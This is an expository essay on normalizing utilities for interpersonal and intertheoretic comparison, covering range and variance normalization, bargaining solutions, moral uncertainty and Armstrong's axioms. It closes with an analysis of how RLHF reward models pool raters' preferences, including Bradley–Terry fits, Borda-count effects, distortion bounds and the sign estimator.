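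This is a good reason to consider options other than x and y, but not to care whether z is available, since Ella's and Finn's opinions of z did not change when it became available. So the reply supports normalizing over all possible options, in which case y wins whether or not z is available.

It is then hard to decide which options count as possible. Suppose we include an option q that Ella and Finn rank between x and z, but that Gus finds so awful that x rises to 0.9 on his scale. Now x wins by 2.9 to 2.8, even if nobody would ever propose q. Dhillon and Mertens assume that the set of options is broad enough to contain everyone's best and worst alternatives. This makes the rule stable, but it also makes ordinary decisions depend on extreme options that are unlikely to arise.

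Gonczarowski and Segev instead measure each person's range over the Pareto frontier, the set of lotteries where no alternative is better for one person without being worse for someone else. Since everyone prefers y to z, z is not on the frontier, and x wins by 2 to 1 with or without it. But a tiny change in Gus's opinion of z would change the winner from x to y. If Gus came to like z very slightly more than y, z would join the frontier, Gus would score z at 1 and y at, say, 0.99, and y would win by 2.79 to 2.

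Peitler and Schlag recommend normalizing over the menu for bargaining, because a fair compromise depends on what the parties can achieve. For public policy, they recommend normalizing over all possible options, because governments make a series of yes-or-no decisions that should be consistent. They warn that a planner who could freely choose which options to normalize over for each decision could justify almost anything.

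### Does everyone's range matter equally?

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that we have no alternative to range normalization if well-being is only the satisfaction of preferences and utility only records how high an outcome stands in a person's ranking.

Suppose Ira and Jill each get their favorite outcome. All their preferences are satisfied, so neither can be better off than the other. If they each get their least favorite outcome, neither has any satisfaction to compare. To claim that Jill's worst outcome is lower than Ira's, we would need to measure something besides preference satisfaction, such as how she feels. So we have to give one score to both best outcomes and another to both worst outcomes. Each person's preferences between lotteries then determine their scores in between.

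The argument applies only if utility is bounded, because otherwise there is no top or bottom to match. The relevant options are everything the person has ever conceived of, not just those available. People who are good at imagining bliss therefore count as worse off than others in the same circumstances, because they are further from the top of their own scale. Hausman defends range normalization as a requirement of the theory that well-being is preference satisfaction, but he takes such strange results as evidence against that theory.

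Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replies that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail. She adds that if we should reject any theory of well-being that doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons, we may have to reject other plausible theories too.

Hausman's argument has a gap, because a lack of evidence for a difference isn't evidence of equality. If we can't tell from preferences whether Jill's best outcome is better than Ira's, we could conclude that the two outcomes are equally good, or that preferences don't allow the comparison.

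Sevilla (2009) objects in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* that range normalization ignores people's mental states. Suppose John is depressed in the outcome he would choose over all others, while someone else is happy in theirs. The rule counts them as equally well off. We can't reply that nobody would be depressed in their favourite outcome, because that is a claim about how people feel, and the rule was supposed to need only facts about what they choose.

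The objection is stronger when the creatures being compared have very different capacities. In a forum discussion of Hausman's article, one commenter points out that if bacteria have preferences, taking a bacterium from its worst state to its best would count as much as doing the same for a human. Another commenter suspects the problem is with utilitarianism rather than the rule.

Peitler and Schlag's analysis of ticket prices shows what equal ranges do in an ordinary policy decision. A monopolist has no production costs and sells to equal numbers of students and adults. At a price of p dollars, students buy 2,000 − 50p tickets and adults buy 7,000 − 100p. If the firm can charge the groups different prices, students pay $20 and adults pay $35. Otherwise, everyone pays $30. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay.

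| | Separate prices | One price | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 | $40,000 |
| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 | $245,000 |
| Students' normalized utility | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Adults' normalized utility | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |

Total surplus is higher with one price, $82,500 against $71,250. Normalized utility favours separate prices, because the students lose 0.19 of their range and the adults gain only 0.08 of theirs. (If fewer than about 29% of the customers were students, one price would win on this measure too.)

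If students value tickets less in dollars because they have less money, range normalization corrects a bias. If they care less about what the firm sells, it gives a minor interest the same weight as a major one. The formula treats both cases the same way because it uses only the fraction of each group's range.

The best defence of equal ranges is therefore that they are fair. Aziz (2019) compares them to giving each voter one vote in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*. People don't get extra votes for having stronger feelings. But we don't usually vote on whether one child gets medicine or four children get another toy, so this defence is more convincing when the stakes are roughly similar.

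Aziz also describes a guarantee that requires no comparison between people. Suppose we measure each person's gain from their worst option. If an option achieves 90% of the highest possible normalized total, no other option could give everybody more than 10/9 of the gain they get from that option. This is true whatever units we use for the gains.

### Lockhart's principle for moral theories

Lockhart proposed the same normalization for choices under moral uncertainty. Under his principle of equity among moral theories, the maximum choice-worthiness of the available options in any decision should be the same on every theory, and so should the minimum. We then choose the option with the highest expected choice-worthiness.

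Sophie's dinner shows the problem with scoring only the available options. Her menu has two dishes, chicken and vegetables. Chicken scores 1 on the theory that permits it, which has 60% of her credence, and 0 on the theory that condemns it. Vegetables score the reverse. The expected scores are 0.6 for chicken and 0.4 for vegetables, so by this principle she should order the chicken. In any choice between two options, the principle compares only the total credence on each side, regardless of the stakes.

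Now suppose Sophie could also skip dinner. On the theory that permits chicken, skipping dinner is ten times as far below the chicken as the vegetables are, and on the other theory it is as good as the vegetables.

| | Permissive theory (60%) | Animal rights theory (40%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Vegetables | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |
| No dinner | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

She should now order the vegetables, although she was never going to skip dinner and hasn't learned anything about animals.

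Normalizing over all possible options would remove this dependence on the menu, but some theories have no best possible option. Under total utilitarianism, adding another happy person is always better, so the range of utilities is infinite and we can't divide by it.

### Range voting and exaggeration

In range voting, each voter gives every candidate a score between 0 and 1, and the candidate with the highest total wins. If the voters report their normalized utilities honestly, the winner is the option that relative utilitarianism ranks first.

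As Aziz notes, normalization stops people from gaining influence by multiplying all their utilities by a million. But they can still exaggerate between 0 and 1. When x, y and z are all available, y wins by 2.8 to 2. If Ella reports 0 for y instead of 0.9, y's total falls to 1.9 and x wins, which she prefers. Gus can't offset this, since he already gives y the highest score and x the lowest. If everyone exaggerates like this, the scores are all 0 or 1 and no longer measure strength of preference.

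This is a problem with asking people for their scores, and it doesn't show that the ranking based on their true utilities is wrong. We could infer the utilities from choices people made for other reasons. We could also penalize exaggeration, as *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) does with the following game.

Each player proposes an option, along with a number between 0 and 1 for every player that represents how good the option is for them. If the proposals agree, the players carry out the option. If not, they consider the proposal with the highest total, and each player in turn either accepts it or takes a payoff equal to the number it gives them. When someone refuses, the others get only what they would have had without an agreement. If a proposal overstates how good its option is for a player, that player has a reason to refuse. In equilibrium, everyone proposes the same option, and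 it has the highest normalized total. The players need to know a lot about one another's preferences for this to work, and voters in a large election don't have that knowledge.

### Bargaining

The relative utilitarian bargaining solution gives each person 0 for the disagreement point and 1 for their best option among those that leave nobody worse off than disagreement. It then selects the option with the highest total. If Ana and Bo stay home when they can't agree, the totals match those in the holiday table, and they go to the mountains.

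Peitler's main argument for this solution concerns coin tosses. Suppose an arbitrator has to give an indivisible object to one of two people, and each gets 1 for receiving it and 0 otherwise. The Nash product is 0 if either person receives the object outright and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they toss a coin, so the Nash solution ranks the toss strictly above either result. An arbitrator who satisfies the vNM axioms cannot rank it that way, because the expected utility of a toss is never higher than the utility of both its outcomes. The relative utilitarian total is 1 in all three cases, so an arbitrator who maximizes it is indifferent.

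Many people think the toss is fairer. Peitler replies that this intuition may depend on things the example leaves out. The two people might care about being treated equally, in which case a public toss gives them a better outcome. A toss is also a sensible way to break a tie, and it prevents a biased arbitrator from helping a friend. We can set these reasons aside by imagining an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret. The toss is then much less attractive. Someone who thinks each person is owed a real chance would still prefer it, but would have to reject the independence axiom for social choices.

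The solutions also divide money differently. In an example adapted from Peitler and Schlag, Ana and Bo have £100 to share and get nothing if they disagree. Ana's normalized utility is her fraction of the money, and Bo's is his fraction to the power of 0.4, so he is more risk averse. The table includes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both people the same fraction of their largest possible gain.

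| Solution | Ana's share | Bo's share | Ana's utility | Bo's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | £65 | £35 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Nash | £71 | £29 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Relative utilitarian | £78 | £22 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Bo gets the least from the relative utilitarian solution because his first few pounds raise his normalized utility a lot. Beyond £22, giving him another pound would raise his normalized utility by less than it would lower Ana's.

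## Is it fairer to equalise the spread of utilities than their range?

Range normalisation uses only the best and worst options to set each scale, so it ignores how the other options are distributed between them. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that we should instead equalise variance, which depends on all the options.

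If a theory or a person assigns the values v₁, …, vₙ to n options, and m is the mean of these values, the variance is

((v₁ − m)² + … + (vₙ − m)²) / n.

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. To normalize, we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation. If someone is indifferent between all the options, we leave their utilities alone. In the holiday example, the standard deviations over the three options are 6.24 for Ana and 3.40 for Bo. Ana's gain from choosing the coast over the mountains becomes 10/6.24 = 1.60, and Bo's loss becomes 6/3.40 = 1.76, so the mountains win, as they did with equal ranges.

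We could equalize other quantities too:

- The mean absolute difference, which is the average gap between two options picked at random.
- The mean absolute deviation from the median, which is the average gap between an option and the median option.
- The gap between the best option and the mean (max–mean).
- The gap between the mean and the worst option (mean–min).

Sepielli mentioned max–mean and Sen mentioned a version of mean–min, both to show that range normalization is arbitrary. Researchers have the same choice when they compare, for example, the output of mathematicians with that of clinical scientists. D’Agostino, Dardanoni and Ghiselli Ricci (2017), in *How to standardize (if you must)*, treat the choice of statistics as subjective. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord think we can do better by asking which method gives equally credible theories equal influence over decisions. They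 call this requirement the principle of equal say.

### Theories with the same range

Suppose there are ten options. A two-level theory assigns 1 to five of them and 0 to the other five, perhaps because those five violate someone's rights. An outlier theory assigns 1 to one option, 0 to another and 0.5 to the remaining eight. The table also includes a theory with one terrible option and the reverse, a theory with one wonderful option.

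| Measure of spread | Two-level | Outlier | One terrible option (nine at 1, one at 0) | One wonderful option (one at 1, nine at 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Max–mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mean–min | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

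Each method divides a theory's values by the number in the table, so a smaller number means more influence. Max–mean scales up the theory with one terrible option nine times as much as its mirror image, and mean–min does the reverse. This seems unfair, since the two theories differ only in which way their values point.

With equal ranges, the two-level theory has a big advantage over the outlier theory. Its values differ by the full range in 25 of the 45 pairs of options, while the outlier theory's do so in only one. At equal range, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the two-level theory and about 0.22 for the outlier theory, so equalising variance gives the outlier theory about 2.24 times the range of the two-level theory. Equalising the mean absolute difference gives it 2.8 times the range, and equalising the deviation from the median gives it 5 times.

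MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrate the problem with equalising ranges using a case in which Sophie can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. If the ranges are equal, the lie is about as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie would then have to tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

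This is a good objection to range normalization, but equal variance does not automatically solve the problem. Suppose the family has four members, half of all options violate the absolutist's rules, and the utilitarian values are close to zero except for a few options at plus or minus ten billion lives. The lie is then 2 standard deviations worse than the truth on the absolutist theory. Saving four lives outweighs this only if the utilitarian standard deviation is below about 200 lives, which requires fewer than one option in 2.5 quadrillion to be at the extremes. The limit is this strict because variance squares deviations, which gives rare extremes a lot of weight. If we equalize the deviation from the median instead, Sophie may lie as long as fewer than one option in 50 million is extreme.

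### Influence as distance from indifference

A theory that values all options equally never affects a decision. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore propose measuring a theory's influence by how far its values are from being equal.

With two options, we can plot a theory's values as a point on a graph. The indifferent theories all lie on the diagonal line where the two values are equal. A theory that assigns −4 and 1 is closest to the indifferent theory that assigns −1.5 to both. Each of its values is 2.5 away from −1.5, so the distance is √(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.54.

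With n options, the closest indifferent theory assigns the mean m to every option, and the distance is

√((v₁ − m)² + … + (vₙ − m)²) = √n × standard deviation.

The paper's appendix leaves out √n, but this doesn't affect the result because n is the same for every theory. Placing all theories at the same distance from indifference therefore gives them equal variance.

This assumes that distance is Euclidean. If we add up the absolute gaps instead, the closest indifferent theory assigns every option the median, and the distance is n times the mean absolute deviation from the median. If we count only the largest gap, the closest indifferent theory assigns every option the value halfway between the best and worst, and the distance is half the range.

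So the argument supports either variance or range normalization, depending on how we measure distance. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Euclidean distance is the only one of these measures that treats all directions in the space alike. That makes the geometry simpler, but it isn't a moral reason to square the gaps between options, and they accept that this argument alone isn't enough to decide between the two normalizations.

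### Influence as voting power

Their other argument borrows the idea of voting power, which is a voter's chance of deciding an election when we know nothing about how others will vote. We start with no information about how someone's credence is divided between theories, add a tiny credence p in one theory, and see how much difference this makes.

Suppose A is better than B by d on this theory. The extra credence raises A's total relative to B's by about pd, which changes the decision only if B was ahead by less than that. Since we know nothing about the other theories, the chance of this is proportional to d. Averaged over all pairs of options, the chance of changing the decision is proportional to the mean absolute difference, so we should equalize the mean absolute difference if every change of decision counts the same.

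But on most theories some decisions matter more than others, so MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord multiply the chance of changing a decision by the size of the improvement, which is also d. The product is d², and its average over random pairs of options is exactly twice the variance. In the ten-option example, this average is 0.5 for the two-level theory and 0.1 for the outlier theory.

(*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes equal variance as making everyone equally likely to change the outcome. Equalizing the mean absolute difference does that, while equal variance equalizes the expected improvement.)

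To say that two theories get the same expected improvement, we need a common unit. The proof uses the normalized scale as that unit, and shows that variance normalization is the only method that gives theories equal influence by its own standard. This is consistent, but it assumes that one normalized unit of improvement counts equally on every theory. The version based only on the chance of changing a decision doesn't need this assumption, and it supports a different method.

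Both versions also assume that our ignorance is symmetric between options. In practice, most theories condemn torture, so giving credence to another theory that condemns it rarely changes a decision about torture, however we scale that theory.

The voting-power argument also implies that fixing the variance of people's reported utilities can encourage them to report honestly. Suppose Ella reports a difference of r between two options when the true difference is d. Her chance of changing the decision is proportional to r, and she gains d if she does, so her expected gain is proportional to rd. If the variance of her reports is fixed, the sum of rd over all pairs is largest when r is proportional to d, which means reporting honestly. With a fixed range, she would do better by pushing her reports towards 0 and 1. But honesty is best only if Ella has no idea how others will vote. If she knows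 that z can't win, she can gain by exaggerating the difference between x and y.

### Splitting an option in two

Variance depends on how we count options. *Moral Uncertainty* gives an example with two theories that both have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| Theory 2 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 22 |

Suppose we realize that there are two ways of doing D, with no morally relevant difference between them. If we count them as separate options, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so equal variance now shrinks theory 2 by about 5% relative to theory 1. As a result, someone with 39% credence in theory 1 should choose D before the split and A after it. Range normalization avoids this problem because repeating a value doesn't change the highest or lowest one.

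MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that we need a measure that assigns each option a share of the space of possibilities. If A, B, C and D each have a share of 1/4, the two ways of doing D have 1/4 between them, so splitting D leaves the variance unchanged.

It is hard to say where the measure comes from. If it consists of your current credences about which options you will face or choose, it changes as you learn, and the exchange rate between theories changes with it. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest using your fundamental prior, meaning the credences you would have before getting any evidence. To compare people rather than theories, we would have to use the same prior for everyone.

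Gustafsson finds it implausible that what you should do now depends on your past priors, and agrees with Marcus Pivato that the measure is an ad hoc addition. He also points out that the measure doesn't help when we add a duplicate to the available options instead of splitting one. The original keeps its share and the duplicate has its own, so the variance of the available options can still change.

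The measure over options can almost entirely determine how two theories compare. Suppose average well-being varies independently of population size and has a mean of zero. Equalising variance then gives a change in average well-being the same weight under total and average utilitarianism when the population equals the root mean square population size. If every option contains 6 billion people, that size is 6 billion. But if 1% of the measure goes to options with 10²⁰ people, it is about 10¹⁹ or more, and the average view dominates almost every real decision. We therefore have to justify the measure before we can say that equal variance treats these theories fairly.

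A measure also lets us normalize many theories that have no best or worst option, which range normalization can't do. The variance is finite if the probability of extreme values falls fast enough. Suppose the values 2ᵏ and −2ᵏ each have probability 1/3ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The median is 0 and the average distance from it is 4, but the variance is infinite because the squares grow faster than the probabilities shrink. In this case we could still equalize the average distance from the median, but not the variance.

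### One decision or all decisions?

Narrow scaling normalizes theories separately for each decision, using only the available options. Broad scaling uses one scale for all decisions, based on the average variance across the sets of options someone might face.

With only two options, every narrow method gives the same result as equal ranges, so equal variance still tells Sophie to order the chicken when the only alternative is vegetables. It can also lead to cycles. Suppose we have three theories:

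| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 40% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 30% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 30% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Narrow scaling recommends B over A and C over B, each with 70% of the credence in favour. But it also recommends A over C, with 60% in favour.

Narrow scaling also faces Gustafsson's objection that a rule can recommend choices that are worse on every theory. Suppose you have 50% credence in each of two theories, and you know that an article you are about to read will raise your credence in one of them to 60%. If it supports the first theory, you will choose between an option worth 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, and an option worth 4 on both. If it supports the second theory, the 5 and the 1 swap places. Narrow scaling ignores the size of the differences, so either way you take the option worth 5 on the theory the article supports. If the first theory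 is true, there is a 60% chance that the article supports it, so your plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and the same holds for the second theory. Always taking the option worth 4 would be better on both theories.

Broad scaling can avoid this result. If it gives the two theories the same scale, a loss of 3 on one outweighs a gain of 1 on the other, and you take the safe option. Broad scaling also allows a decision about lying to matter more on a Kantian theory than on a utilitarian one. For reasons like these, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer broad scaling. *Moral Uncertainty* tentatively prefers narrow scaling, partly because nobody knows where an option falls in the distribution of all possible options. That makes broad scaling hard to use, but it doesn't make narrow scaling's recommendations any better.

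Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, train programs with a form of broad scaling. For each moral theory, they calculate the variance in utility between the available actions in each situation, then average it over the situations the program encounters. This measure is concrete but depends on the program's own behaviour, since its actions affect which situations it encounters later.

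### Armstrong's axioms

Stuart Armstrong worked on the same problem with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, but reached a different view. His paper *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* (2017) starts with a case where all the methods agree. Suppose that, after rescaling, two utility functions assign the same five values, −1, 0.5, 2, 3 and 3.5, to five strategies, but in a different order. We can then describe someone who is unsure which function is right as having a single utility function and being unsure which strategy leads to which value. That is ordinary uncertainty, so they should maximise expected utility using the two functions without rescaling them further.

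In a comment, Cotton-Barratt suspects that this gets "something for nothing". That seems justified if one theory can be an amplified version of another. Two theories could then have the same pattern of values but a thousand times as much at stake on one of them, and redescribing the uncertainty would hide the difference. If there is no fact about whether more is at stake on one theory than on another, the argument is more persuasive, but it applies only when the patterns match. The two-level and outlier theories have different patterns, so we need other principles to compare them.

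Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* finds no method better than the others in every way, but gives range normalization the best formal properties:

| Property | Range | Variance | Mean absolute difference | Max–mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theory and its mirror image get the same scale | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duplicate options make no difference | Yes | No | No | No |
| Irrelevant observations make no difference | Yes | No | No | Yes |

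The last property is about details that don't matter on any of the theories, such as the colour of the ink in a document. Suppose you will either serve on a jury or teach a class tomorrow, with equal probability. On one theory, only your choice in court matters, and on the other, only your choice in class. In each case the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. A policy specifies what you will do in each situation, so there are four policies. Their expected values have a standard deviation of 0.25 on both theories.

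Now suppose the court papers are equally likely to be in black or blue ink. A policy can specify a different choice for each colour, so there are eight policies. Many of them get one colour right and the other wrong, which reduces the standard deviation on the court theory to 0.18. The standard deviation on the classroom theory is still 0.25. Because of the ink, equalising the variances now gives the court theory 1.41 times as much weight as before.

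This is a serious problem if we calculate the variance over whole policies, as Armstrong does, but not if we calculate it for each decision and then take the average, as MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose. Splitting the court case into two equally likely cases with the same options leaves that average unchanged.

Armstrong's framework also includes a symmetry axiom, under which relabelling the strategies makes no difference. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* objects that real strategies and outcomes differ in ways this ignores, such as how achievable they are. Adding impossible outcomes that one theory rates as extreme and a second rates as close to neutral shouldn't increase the second theory's influence. Range normalization is especially vulnerable to this, since a single extreme outcome can change the whole scale. With variance normalization, we can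 give impossible outcomes a measure of zero.

### Who is owed an equal say?

It is hard to see how a theory, unlike a person, could be treated unfairly. If much more is at stake on one theory than on another, giving both equal influence misrepresents them. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord disagree among themselves about whether we can learn anything about how theories really compare by giving them equal influence.

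They suggest two other uses for equalizing variance. The first is to prevent fanaticism, even if we know that the stakes differ. But this ignores information about how much is at stake, and we would need a reason to ignore it here and not when we are uncertain about ordinary facts. The second, which *Moral Uncertainty* adopts, is to set a scale only when there is no fact about how the stakes compare. This is easier to defend, because we need some scale and have no true one to misrepresent. Equal variance is then a reasonable default, provided we have a defensible measure.

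Fairness is a better reason for giving parties an equal say when those parties are people, but people can also refuse to take part. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* rejects variance normalization for compromises because it can leave someone worse off than they would be with no agreement.

For example, suppose Ana and Bo could each do the other a favour. Ana's favour would lower her utility by 6 and raise Bo's by 2, while Bo's would lower his by 1 and raise Ana's by 5, each measured on their own scale. Over the four possible outcomes, the standard deviations are 3.91 for Ana and 1.12 for Bo. After dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, Ana's favour lowers her utility by 1.54 and raises Bo's by 1.79, and Bo's lowers his by 0.89 and raises Ana's by 1.28. The total is therefore highest if both do their favours, which leaves Ana worse off by 1 on her original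 scale than if neither did. Range normalization gives the same result, so the example is a reason to take the disagreement point into account, not to prefer equal ranges.

Equal variance can also be unfair to people with many serious needs. Suppose two friends choose from ten restaurants. One uses a wheelchair and can get into only five of them. The other likes all the restaurants except one of those five, where they dislike the music. If each friend gives 1 to the restaurants that suit them and 0 to the rest, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3. Equalising variance divides each friend's scores by their standard deviation, so being unable to get in counts for 1/0.5 = 2 and disliking the music counts for 1/0.3 = 3.33. If the only free tables are at the restaurant with the music and at one with steps, the one with steps gets the higher total. With equal ranges, the two restaurants would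 tie.

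## Which units do AI systems use when they combine people's preferences?

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical reward, and then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. Raters disagree, so the reward model has to combine their preferences, and its rewards must be in some unit.

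### A unit made of noise

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, the formula we used earlier to fit utilities to inconsistent choices. It assumes that a rater picks answer x over answer y with probability

p = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Solving for the difference in reward gives

r(x) − r(y) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Someone who picks x 73% of the time has a difference of 1, and someone who picks it 99% of the time has a difference of 4.6.

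Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the differences between those rewards. Raters never compare answers to different prompts, so each prompt has its own arbitrary constant. But doubling the rewards would change the predicted probability that a rater prefers the higher-reward answer, for example from 73% to 88%, so the data determine the unit.

This may look like the unit that preferences between lotteries failed to provide, but it only measures how random the choices are, as it did for the agent who chose less reliably when tired. If a rater has utilities u and picks x with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where η is the rater's precision, the fitted reward is ηu, and the choices reveal only this product. (By the usual 75% standard, a just noticeable difference is ln 3, or about 1.1 units of reward, so adding up people's rewards amounts to counting noticeable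 differences.)

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) assumes, in its account of the standard method, that every rater's choices are equally noisy. We could drop this assumption and estimate who is more careful if all raters had the same tastes, but when their tastes differ too, we can't tell whether a rater is more careful or has stronger preferences.

Asking for scores instead of choices doesn't solve the problem. *PEBS* (2026) points out that some raters spread their scores widely across a scale from 0 to 100 and others keep them close together, so a reward model fitted to everyone's scores describes an average rater who matches no real person.

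### What happens when we pool raters

Suppose 40% of raters pick x over y with probability 0.99, and the other 60% pick x with probability 0.15. There are at least three ways to combine them:

| Method | Reward of x minus reward of y | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fit one reward model to everyone's choices | −0.06 | y |
| Fit each group separately and average the rewards | +0.80 | x |
| Do the same, but make the second group's unit four times as large | −2.3 | y |

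In the pooled data, x wins 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 48.6% of the time, so its reward is slightly lower than y's. When the groups are fitted separately, the first prefers x by 4.60 and the second prefers y by 1.73, so the weighted average favors x by 0.4 × 4.60 − 0.6 × 1.73 = 0.80. This average assumes that both groups are equally precise. If the second group answered carelessly and had a quarter of the first group's precision, each unit of its reward would stand for four times as much utility, and y would win. The result switches from x to y once the second group's unit stands for more than about 1.77 times as much utility as the first's.

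Most developers use the first method, which implicitly makes a comparison between people. If the first group's preference became twice as strong, its probability of picking x would rise from 0.99 to 0.9999, but the pooled share would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proves that, under some simplifying assumptions, the pooled fit is a weighted average of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs of answers, where p is the person's probability of picking a given answer in the pair. The weight is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and about 0.01 for someone who is 99% sure, so the most decided people have the least weight.

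In one example, 70% of users prefer an option by 1 unit and 30% prefer the alternative by M units. The first group chooses its preferred option 73% of the time, which alone gives that option 0.7 × 0.73 = 51% of all choices, so the option gets the higher reward however large M is. With M = 10, users are on average 2.3 units worse off with that option than with the alternative.

More data of the same kind can't fix this. Option x would also win 48.6% of the time if every rater were almost indifferent and picked it with probability 0.486. The average reward difference would then be −0.06 instead of +0.80, but the pooled choices would look the same.

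### The fit is a Borda count

With more than two answers, the pooled reward model ranks them by Borda score, as the Borda count discussed earlier does, provided it is the best Bradley–Terry fit to unlimited data and has a separate reward for each answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer's Borda score as the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random answer from the comparison set.

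At the best fit, slightly raising or lowering the reward of x doesn't improve the predictions, so the predicted share of comparisons that x wins must equal its actual share. Because the predicted share rises with the reward of x, answers that win more often have higher rewards.

The ranking therefore depends on which answers are in the comparison set. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, so A has the higher reward. Now add C, a clumsier wording of B that everyone ranks just below B. A wins 60% of its comparisons with both B and C, so its score is 0.6. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, which averages to 0.7, so B now has the higher reward. This problem is realistic because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours. Like variance normalization, it requires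 a measure over the options, in this case a measure of how similar two answers are.

Real reward models also have to score answers they haven't seen, so they can't set each answer's reward separately. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a model whose reward is a linear function of an answer's features can rank answer A below answer B even when every rater prefers A.

### How much average utility can we lose?

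In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility can be lost by learning from comparisons. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose everyone has precision 5. For 20% of users, one special answer has utility 1 and all the others have utility 0. For the remaining 80%, the special answer has utility 0 and all the others have utility 0.1. The special answer beats any other answer with probability 0.2 × σ(5) + 0.8 × σ(−0.5), which is almost exactly one half, and the other answers also tie with each other. The pooled data therefore don't distinguish the special answer from the rest, even though its average utility is 0.2, which is 2.5 times the others' average of 0.08.

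Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

if each user makes one comparison and there may be many answers. With η = 5, this is 2.53. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), an alternative to RLHF described below, achieves this bound. RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the bound, or 6.4, when the trained model can move as far as it likes from the model it started from. If it has to stay close, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η.

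The bound rises with precision because perfectly consistent choices show only the order of a person's preferences. Someone who always picks x might prefer it slightly or enormously. We can learn something about the strength of a preference from noise in the choices, but only if we know how noisy people's choices are.

Earlier work on distortion put people on a common scale by making each person's utilities sum to 1, or by range normalization. Gölz and colleagues only require utilities to lie between 0 and 1, so some people can have a wider range than others. But they also assume that everyone has the same η, so two people who choose one option over another with the same probability must have the same difference in utility between those options. In the example with two groups of raters, x comes out better because of this assumption.

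Distortion requires a meaningful zero, as does a guarantee of getting within 10% of the best option. Adding 1 to every utility in the example with the special answer lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 1.11. The bounds are therefore informative only if a utility of 0 represents something definite, such as the value of a useless answer.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a different way of fitting the reward model, called the sign estimator. The usual method penalizes a reward model according to how improbable each rater's choice is under the model. The sign estimator counts only how often the rater picked the answer with the higher reward.

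This recovers the order of average utilities if people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average. In that case, for every user who likes x more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount, so the answer most users prefer also has the higher average utility. This assumption fails for our two groups of raters. With only one pair of answers, the sign estimator selects the one chosen more often, which is y, even though x has the higher average fitted reward.

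The researchers tested their method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They had the language model GPT-4o-mini estimate the probability that each simulated person would prefer one answer to another, for 43,834 pairs. They fitted a utility function to each person's probabilities and treated the average of these functions as the truth. Then they generated individual choices and tried to recover the average from the pooled data.

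With 200,000 choices, the usual method's estimate was 63° away from the true average, and the sign estimator's was 41° away. The usual method disagreed with the average about which answer was better in roughly 13% of pairs, and the sign estimator did in roughly 8%. The simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the sign estimator seems fairly robust. But the "true" average is an average of fitted utilities, with each simulated person's utilities measured in a unit set by that person's noise. The experiment shows that the sign estimator gets closer to that average, but not that the average weighs people correctly.

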